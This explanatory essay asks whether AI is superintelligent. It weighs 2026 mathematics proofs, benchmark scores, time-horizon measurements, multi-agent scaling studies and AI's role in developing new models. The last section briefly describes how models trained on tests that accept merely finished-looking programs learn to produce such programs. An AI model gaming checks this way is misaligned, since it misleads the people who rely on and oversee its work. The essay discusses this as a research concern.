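"AI beats humans at every task" can mean that for each task some AI beats people, or that a single AI beats people at all of them. In logical notation, with B(s, t) for "system s beats people at task t", the weaker claim is ∀t ∃s B(s, t) and the stronger one is ∃s ∀t B(s, t). A hypothetical example with three systems and three tasks shows the difference.

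| | Chess | Proving theorems | Persuading donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Beats people | Loses | Loses |
| System B | Loses | Beats people | Loses |
| System C | Loses | Loses | Beats people |

For each task compared, some AI system outperforms humans, but no single system outperforms them on every task. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is one intellect, so it requires a single system that outperforms humans by a large margin on all, or very nearly all, of these tasks.

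An engineer could connect A, B and C to a program that sends each task to the right system, and the combination would fill its row. Bostrom's definition allows for this, because he accepted that a group of lesser minds might qualify. But most work isn't already divided into separate tasks. A doctor running a drug trial has to do statistics, persuade patients to take part and notice when something looks odd, often in the same afternoon, and a program that sends each part to a different system may miss how they are connected.

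The best chess player is not the best number theorist, so an AI that outperformed the best person in every domain would have to beat a different specialist in each. That is much harder than being more capable overall than any one person.

### Research mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI outperforms experts comes from mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains research-level problems whose answers software can check. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is too easy to show differences between the best models.

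Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the errors can't explain much of the rise, because if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model would still have scored about 58%.

Open problems are a better test of whether AI can surpass people, because there is no known answer for a model to have memorised. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Nine outside mathematicians, including Gowers, verified it and wrote it up. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000.

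On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts at once. Counts range from 706 to 722, partly because some count results and others count documents. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that the company claimed to have solved more than 300 important open problems. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Heriot-Watt University, found that the releases probably settled eight of the ten problems he had most hoped to see solved in his career, including the Boone–Higman conjecture, which he was working on at the time. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that experts found impressive work among the manuscripts but also errors and unreadable texts.

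OpenAI has not said how many problems its models attempted, so their failure rate is unknown. The releases show that AI can solve many problems that specialists had failed to solve, but not what share of open problems it can solve. Some of the solved problems may also have been neglected ones that a specialist could have solved with a free year, though that is less plausible for the famous problems.

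### How far the proofs have been checked

Many of these proofs have a Lean version, and a successful check guarantees that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the original problem. If there is also a paper in ordinary language, someone has to confirm that it contains the same argument as the code. The major results of the autumn vary in how well they meet these conditions.

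Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed the most thorough checks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it with "full confidence" the day after he released it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

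The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is almost certainly correct. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, which also passed. The Lean and Mathlib communities had reported confirming the statement on 21 November, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* wrote that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet done so.

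*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to its written proof. It also proved that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, though an algorithm could still translate particular papers faithfully. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the result holds, but the Lean check does not show that the written proof mathematicians are trying to read is correct.

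Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a rival 79-page paper on 20 November, claiming that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. Hindustan Times found that the paper's files did not yet include a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

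The difficulty in the Yang–Mills problem was stating the theorem correctly. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe forces between particles, and the prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed the existence part on 26 October. A committee of five physicists who reviewed the work declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Two weeks later, the committee described its review in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI's original theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that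 OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description, sits on the committee. The committee's tests show that the theory is the right one, but they don't establish whether the proof meets the prize's terms. Edward Witten, the description's other author, calls the result a "very important milestone" but guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off".

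### What the mathematics shows about ability

Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof together. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he wrote, and supplied key steps that he admits he has not mastered. A mathematician working with AI therefore beat all the mathematicians working without it, and Claude did part of the work better than an expert could.

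Even that may be too strong. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a person reached the result at about the same time, and the AI's advantage would be that it worked faster and produced a proof that a computer could check within a day.

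People still explain proofs much better than AI systems do. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University as saying that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. Mathematicians wanted an explanation more than confirmation, since hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

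It isn't clear how much of this reflects a lasting limit. Companies have trained models to find proofs that pass a check, but no program can score how much a reader learns. People can also learn from AI proofs. A week after the Erdős counterexample appeared, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

Before the Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet and win general acceptance, and two years must pass, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

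### Puzzles, exams, computer use and persuasion

Good results in mathematics might not carry over to other work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This conjecture is untested, but other benchmarks are relevant to it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve each environment, though one person could not necessarily solve them all. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

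GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day in September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes a model information about each situation and carries out the moves it chooses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing its context, the text it has available while it works. In a long game, a model that loses track of what earlier moves revealed has to discover it again.

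The Standard score is better for comparing models. The higher score is also legitimate for comparing AI with people, since people use notes and memory too, and customers buy the model together with its software. But the 37-point gap shows that much of the performance depended on the software around the model. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

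Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, contains about 2,500 difficult questions from more than a hundred subjects. Specialists wrote the questions, and most have short answers that software can grade. No single person could answer more than a small part of the exam, so a system could outscore every individual while still doing worse than the relevant specialist on each question. A perfect score would show that a system can answer questions with known answers, but it would be weak evidence that the system could plan a study or notice that a question is badly posed.

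Tests of computer use, such as OSWorld 2.0, give an agent jobs to do in ordinary software. Their results depend heavily on how they score partly completed jobs. Binary scoring gives a point only if the whole job is right, while partial scoring gives credit for each correct part. Suppose a job has 20 independent parts and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Its partial score averages 95%, but it completes the whole job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The partial score may matter to a colleague who can fix the last mistake, but only the binary score matters to someone who wants to hand the job over without checking it. A human baseline has to use the same rule, because people also make mistakes in long computer tasks.

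AI has also been tested against experts in persuasion, the area furthest from mathematics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than a study that only asks people whether they changed their minds. However, the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and skill at raising donations may not extend to negotiating a treaty or winning over a colleague during years of working together. Still, the result counts against the idea that AI surpasses experts only where a computer can check the answer.

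### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

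METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. Scientific American describes the measure as how long a model can reliably sustain a task, which is a common misreading. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and it fails half the time, so the horizon doesn't show what the model can do reliably.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% in a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

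The horizon is much shorter if the user wants more reliability. METR's curve has roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h/4^(1/b). If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is just under 10 minutes. A smaller b makes the gaps wider. The reason is that a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake that the model doesn't notice, so an acceptable failure rate of one in five rules out most of the long tasks that a coin-flip standard lets in. An employer who asks whether AI can replace a day of someone's work usually has a figure well above 50% in mind.

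METR can no longer measure the best models well. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and its suite contains few long enough for that. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks take a lot of expert time to prepare. If three skilled people each have to complete a 40-hour task to establish its length, that task requires 120 hours of work before any model attempts it, and a suite needs many such tasks. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability.

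METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, so even a perfect measurement would cover only part of the comparison between AI systems and employees. An employee's 16 hours of work usually include finding out what the manager wanted and remembering what went wrong last month.

### Uneven ability and the missing ladder

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who can prove theorems can nearly always read a map and plan a party. AI systems don't follow this pattern, so success at a hard task is a poor guide to whether a system can do an easy one.

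Riemer and Peter base their "no single ladder" objection on differences between human intelligence and AI. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), which republishes their reply to Altman, they grant that AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis with empathy. But they argue that human intelligence comes from having a body with needs and from learning continuously by acting in the world, and that a language model does neither. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether humans or AI are more intelligent.

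Their argument rules out claims such as "AI is halfway to human intelligence", which assume a single scale with a halfway point. A capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, can rank models, but a model's rank depends on which benchmarks the index's makers include.

Superintelligence can be defined without a single scale of intelligence, by setting a threshold for each task and checking whether a system passes all of them. If one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than another, she is better across those events however they are weighted. The weighting matters only when each athlete wins some events. AI systems currently outperform people at some tasks but not others, so Riemer and Peter are right that the question of which is better overall has no definite answer at present. It would have one if a single system outperformed people at nearly every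 task.

The reply works only if the list of tasks includes what Riemer and Peter think machines lack. Learning on the job can be tested like any other task, by giving a person and an AI system an unfamiliar role for six months and comparing how much each improves. A list of only short, self-contained questions would leave this out and could lead people to declare a superintelligence too early.

The successes of 2026 also came from several different systems. An unreleased version of Claude helped with the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the Yang–Mills proof, GPT-6 Astra holds the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the persuasion study appeared before OpenAI released Astra. These results support the claim that for many tasks some AI beats people, but they don't show that one AI beats people at all of these tasks, let alone at virtually everything. Individual systems are becoming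 able to do more kinds of tasks, though. The systems that won Olympiad silver in 2024 could do little except mathematics, while the best models of 2026 also write software and hold conversations.

### Counting the tasks that are left

To find out whether the set of tasks left to humans is shrinking, researchers would need a list of tasks fixed in advance and drawn from what people do, with a baseline, a time limit and a required success rate for each. Every year, they could then report the share of tasks that at least one AI system passes and the highest share that any single system passes. In the imaginary table above, these shares are 100% and 33%. Superintelligence requires a single system to pass nearly all the tasks, each by a wide margin.

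None of the tests described here samples human work in this way. Researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and discard a benchmark once models master it. They then build a new one from tasks that current models fail, so scores start low. Someone who looks only at the newest tests will therefore see AI fall short, while company announcements show only its successes.

A few lists of problems predate AI's results on them. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems in 2000, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Since then, AI has contributed to a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to apparent solutions of Navier–Stokes and to part of the Yang–Mills problem. AI has also solved almost all of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. On lists like these, the number of tasks that AI cannot do is clearly falling fast. However,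 these lists cover mathematics, and nobody has a comparable count for the work of a nurse, a judge or a head teacher.

The answer also depends on how the researchers weight the tasks. If every task counts equally, a thousand small clerical tasks outweigh running a hospital. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would better reflect the economy, but people move to new tasks when machines take over the old ones. Mathematicians now vet formal statements, trace uncredited sources and try to extract ideas from millions of lines of code, which hardly any of them did in 2025. A task list from that year would therefore show mathematicians' share of the work falling faster than a list of their current tasks would.

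## What many AI systems can do together

No single AI system outperforms people at virtually everything, but many systems working together might, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for that. Anthropic alone runs tens of thousands of agents at once. How much more many agents can achieve than one depends largely on whether the work can be divided and how often the agents make the same mistakes.

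### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

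Running a model faster brings it closer to the speed form of superintelligence only if it can already do what a typical human mind does. A model that can't learn from a month on the job still can't when it runs a hundred times faster. Speed also helps less when an agent has to wait for a slow experiment to finish.

A company can copy a model to get more workers with the same skills as soon as it has the compute to run them, whereas raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years. But copies help only if the work can be divided into parts. In the guide's example of looking for a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one.

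Neither method directly produces the quality form of superintelligence. A thousand dogs would presumably be no more likely to reach a human insight than the one sped-up dog that Vinge imagined, because more attempts can't help if each has no chance of success.

Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they all have the same "indirect reach". A large group of ordinary researchers, for example, might design a better kind of mind. A collective of agents could therefore matter for the singularity even if it were superhuman only at AI research.

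### What the group has to beat

A group of AI agents could be compared with one expert, with a firm or with all of humanity. Outperforming one expert proves little, since ordinary teams of people do that on any large project. Humanity is itself a collective intelligence whose members divide work, write down what they learn and correct one another, so no one person has to understand how to make both vaccines and microchips.

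Bostrom's definition sets the highest of these standards. It requires a system whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as Leo and Pablo report in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Current cognitive systems include the best firms and the scientific community as well as individuals.

### How many workers 30,000 agents amount to

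About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic disclosed the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so the agents work as many hours as 30,000 × 168 ÷ 40 = 126,000 full-time workers. This calculation doesn't estimate what the agents achieve. Other assumptions, made up for illustration, change the result a lot.

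| Assumption, each added to those above it | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| An agent's hour equals a person's hour | 126,000 |
| Only one hour in ten is useful | 12,600 |
| Three agents, on average, duplicate each piece of work | 4,200 |
| A useful hour covers twelve hours of human work | 50,400 |

The last line accounts for speed, since an agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person two hours. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the right values, so the number of agents is very weak evidence of how much work they do. It also doesn't show that the agents work together, and thirty thousand agents doing unrelated tasks are not a collective intelligence.

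Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these agents, each averaged about one decision every 80 seconds. Between decisions, the agents could have spent much of their time waiting for programs to run or reasoning at length.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a rough check. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a large increase, but less than would be expected if the company had really added 126,000 capable researchers. Wasted hours, duplicated work or a shortage of compute for experiments could each explain the gap. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

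Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that compared a group of Claude agents with two human researchers. Both worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that there were nine agents, which shared their findings on a forum.

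The agents got further, but they also spent more time. If each human researcher worked 40 hours, the people recovered about 0.29 percentage points per hour and the agents about 0.12. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the last points are probably harder to gain than the first. Still, the agents' advantage may have come from working more hours, not from doing better work in each hour. Anthropic also says that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

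### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents with groups. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organising the agents, and gave a whole group the same maximum number of steps as a single agent. Some groups had a coordinator, some discussed the task as equals, and some did both. In "independent" groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The table shows how the groups' average scores differed from a single agent's.

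| Kind of task | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Using several agents helps with financial analysis because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. It makes planning in Minecraft worse, since each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A coordinated group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were immediately available, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

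Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Groups could remain useful as models improve, because people will give better models harder tasks. At the frontier of research, one agent usually fails, which leaves plenty of room for a group to help. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

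Many reports of successful groups don't control for the amount of compute. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of about five workers beat a single agent at programming, but they cost much more to run. When the lead agent waited for its workers to finish, the teams also took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as the single agent. Letting all the agents continue without waiting was faster, but it lowered the score by about six points when guidance was minimal.

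*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, using the same number of model calls for each. The team scored 0.015 higher, a difference well within chance. It only tied with the single agent even when it used two to three times as much compute.

*PACE* (2026) examines why earlier studies of groups of agents reached different results, including one by Tran and Kiela on questions that take several steps of reasoning. When Tran and Kiela allowed only 100 tokens of thinking (a token is a fragment of a word), agents that debated the answer beat a single agent by about eight points, but this limit cut off all the agents' reasoning partway. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent led by two to four points.

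*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) provides the best evidence that cooperation itself helps. It compares teams with the same number of agents working alone. Each agent, a copy of the fairly small model Qwen3.8-27B, had 12 hours. On the KDA Chunk Forward task, an average team of ten scored 13.1, while the best of 100 lone agents scored 11.8. On a task that involved translating mathematics into Lean, the best of five teams scored 45.8 out of 100, while the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0. A likely reason is that team members can build on one another's partial results over many hours, while each lone agent starts from nothing.

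The effect of team size depended on the task. On Graph Node Classification, twenty teams of five did no better than agents working alone, but both teams of fifty scored a perfect 100. On Dabic Gravity Inversion, the score changed little as the teams grew, then fell to 27.5 when all 100 agents formed one team. Running several teams gives some protection against bad ideas, because one team's mistake can't mislead the others.

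### What coordination costs

If every agent reads a message from every other agent, ten agents read 90 messages in each round and a hundred read 9,900. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats this as a trade-off within a fixed budget, since tokens used for reading can't be used for thinking. If each agent has 10,000 tokens and each message takes up 500, reading uses a fifth of the budget in a group of five and all of it in a group of 21. The best group size therefore depends on how long and how useful the messages are.

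Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the idea to agents that build web applications. It cites studies in which performance levelled off or declined as groups grew, and attributes this to redundant output, limited diversity and coordination overhead. Using one agent as a coordinator reduces the number of messages, because a hundred workers then need only a hundred channels, but everything has to pass through that agent, which may become overloaded.

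Mistakes can also spread from one agent to the next. Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked the work. These figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused, but the share of failed tasks rose by only about 10% to 30%.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all think alike. On a harder question, where each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote with independent errors lowers that chance to about 2%.

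Copies of one model are more like the people who all think alike. They share the same adjustable numbers, learned from the same training data, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Randomness in how a model picks each word leads copies to an answer by different routes, but it doesn't give any copy knowledge that the others lack. A hundred people have different teachers, jobs and memories, so one of them may know why the obvious answer is wrong.

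A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, averaging the answers of N agents is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. However many agents there are, this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a million agents are worth no more than two independent ones.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured a similar loss. Its title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than they do alone. On difficult exam questions, 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were equivalent to only 1.12 independent agents when they debated and 1.21 when each corrected its own work. Debate raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.9%, while self-correction raised it to 58.7% with about a twelfth as many input tokens per effective agent. The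 model is old and weak, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

This loss applies when many agents answer the same question. If thirty copies each translate a different chapter of a book, together they translate thirty times as much as one copy would. But if the model misunderstands a technical term, all thirty chapters will probably contain the same mistake, and a thirty-first copy that proofreads them may not notice it.

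A company can offset some of this by mixing models from different developers, though their training data still overlaps. It can also give each agent different documents or a different hypothesis to pursue, and keep the agents from communicating until each has its own answer. The best remedy is a check that doesn't depend on any model's output, such as a laboratory experiment or a Lean proof checker, because it rejects a wrong answer however many agents agree on it.

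Copies also have advantages over people. Bostrom points out that they could share goals and, for some kinds of AI, memories. A company can also pass on a lesson one agent has learned by adding it to every other agent's instructions, while a human firm has to retrain its staff one by one. Members of a research group should agree about what has already been tried and differ in their guesses about what to try next. But copies of one model easily make similar guesses and lose track of one another's work.

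### Whether a collective superintelligence already exists

A collective superintelligence has to be a system whose parts contribute to a common result. The strongest argument that AI is already one is based on the combined abilities of separate systems, from proving theorems to persuading donors. But a mathematics model at OpenAI and a chatbot in a bank don't share problems or correct each other's work, so their abilities don't add up to the ability to run a hospital.

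Anthropic's agents are a better candidate because they work for one organisation, but they do mostly research and engineering, which is far from "many very general domains". They also depend on people. Mint reports that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area of AI research and development that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's results come from people and agents working together, and the people still choose most of the goals.

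Anthropic writes that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, and that with further gains it could do the work of 100,000 people. Anthropic gives no measurement to support the claim about today. Even if both claims are right, the company would do only as much work as existing firms with 100,000 employees, none of which vastly outstrips all other cognitive systems. Each of the 100 people would also have to oversee the work of a thousand. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

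A sceptic can object more generally that firms and scientific communities have been superhuman for centuries, and no singularity followed. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone. The manufacturer is not a collective superintelligence on Bostrom's wording, because the comparison includes other firms and the rest of humanity. But such examples do show that a group can far exceed any individual without setting off runaway progress.

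AI collectives differ from firms in ways that might change this. A firm can't copy its best engineer, make her think faster or redesign her brain. The number of human scientists grows slowly, while the number of agents can grow as fast as a company can buy compute. Firms also react more slowly than the people in them. According to the reading-group guide, an employee can react at once when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, but the company may need months to change its procedures. Agents could shorten some of these delays, though perhaps not those caused by waiting for customers, courts or experiments.

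Even with human scientists, it is unclear how much more a larger workforce would achieve. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. He bases this on his own counts, which the discussion doesn't include. Lists of "significant" advances are also limited in length, so the count per scientist would tend to fall as the number of scientists grew. He blames limited attention, since scientists can't read most of what others publish. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, says the easy discoveries ran out. He says the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, and each later one was much harder.

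If limited attention is holding back research, agents that can read every paper might remove that limit, and a large group of them could achieve far more than the same number of people. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, a million agents would face the same hard experiments as human researchers.

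## How AI takes part in building its successors

AI companies develop new models in a repeating cycle. Researchers choose a question, design experiments, write and debug code, prepare training data, judge the results and decide which changes go into the next model. AI systems now do most of the coding and a growing share of the other work. People still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust.

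### One cycle of model development

People still make most of the decisions about which problems to work on and where to look for their causes when developing AI models. For example, a team that wants its next model to stop giving up halfway through long programming jobs first has to decide whether the problem deserves scarce compute and whether the cause is more likely to lie in the training data or in the software around the model. Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), an article in Der Spiegel, quotes Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford before joining OpenAI. Yang says that a truly self-improving system could break the single instruction to develop a superintelligence into smaller tasks, but that people still have to tell today's models which part of the code to improve. AI has also made choosing what to work on more important.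 Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Models can often design experiments once someone has set the goal and the scoring. Anthropic's agents did this when studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

To test models' judgement on open-ended research, Anthropic looked at real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's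 next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

These results suggest that Claude is more useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck than as a replacement. A model with these scores would have the better idea in 64% of the moments when a researcher is going astray and 20% of the others. It would therefore have the better idea more than half the time only if the researcher were going astray in more than 68% of all moments, and good researchers presumably don't go wrong that often.

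Coding is the step that has changed most. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

Claude also runs the code and looks for the cause when something breaks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. These figures are only rough, because another copy of Claude decided which sessions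 counted as successes and the mix of tasks changed over time.

The imaginary team's next step is to make training material. A model can write thousands of long programming jobs, with tests that check whether each is finished. Copies of the model then attempt the jobs, and the team trains the next model on the attempts that pass. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data. This method works only if the tests are good. If a test accepts programs that merely look finished, the next model will learn to write programs like that, so someone has to make sure the tests reward what the team wants.

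AI also helps judge results. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website. Yang considers verification the main gap between today's systems and autonomous ones. If an AI system can't tell whether its last change was an improvement, its improvement loop may stop after one round.

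Finally, someone has to decide which changes go into the next model. This is hard to automate because a full training run costs too much to repeat for every candidate, so the team must guess from small experiments. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, as partly happened with the agents' result on weak supervision. According to Mint, Anthropic has found no area of its research in which Claude takes a problem from discovery to a deployed solution without human help.

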